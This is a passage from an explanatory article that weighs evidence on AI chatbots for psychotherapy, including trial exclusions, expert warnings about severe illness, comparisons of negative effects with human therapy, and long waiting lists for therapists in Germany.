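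Nor does it support using any chatbot alone for severe illness or in a crisis. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* points out that most trials focus on mild to moderate depression and anxiety and often exclude people with severe illness, several disorders or a high risk of suicide. The Swedish researchers, for example, excluded anyone with severe depression or a recent suicide attempt. The paper argues that developers should either test chatbots on a broader range of patients or present them as tools for specific, limited problems.

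*Chatbots bieten Risiken für psychisch kranke Menschen*, a November 2026 news report in Deutsches Ärzteblatt, quotes Phillip Klein of the German psychiatric association DGPPN. Klein thinks that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude could endanger people with severe mental disorders. This is an expert's judgment given at a congress, not the result of a new study. Klein also noted that meta-analyses of AI treatment include studies from many years ago, which is a reason to be cautious about their good results too.

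Human therapy also has limits. Hlynsson and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 40% of people with social anxiety disorder do not recover fully even after the best available treatments. In their trial, people who received human feedback reported an average of 3.7 negative effects, such as more anxiety or the return of painful memories, compared with 4.4 for people who received AI feedback, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of this distress is a normal part of facing one's fears, so a fair comparison has to count harm in both groups rather than only check whether a chatbot ever causes any.

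Many people also have no therapist available. The psychologist Christiane Eichenberg puts the average wait for therapy in Germany at 20 weeks, according to Schwäbische's *Kann eine KI bei psychischen Problemen helfen?* (2026). For someone with moderate depression on that waiting list, the alternative to a chatbot is waiting, so a trial against a waiting list is the relevant comparison. A chatbot can be worth using during those weeks even if it works less well than a therapist. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who is thinking about suicide, who should not be waiting and can get help the same day from a crisis line or an emergency department.
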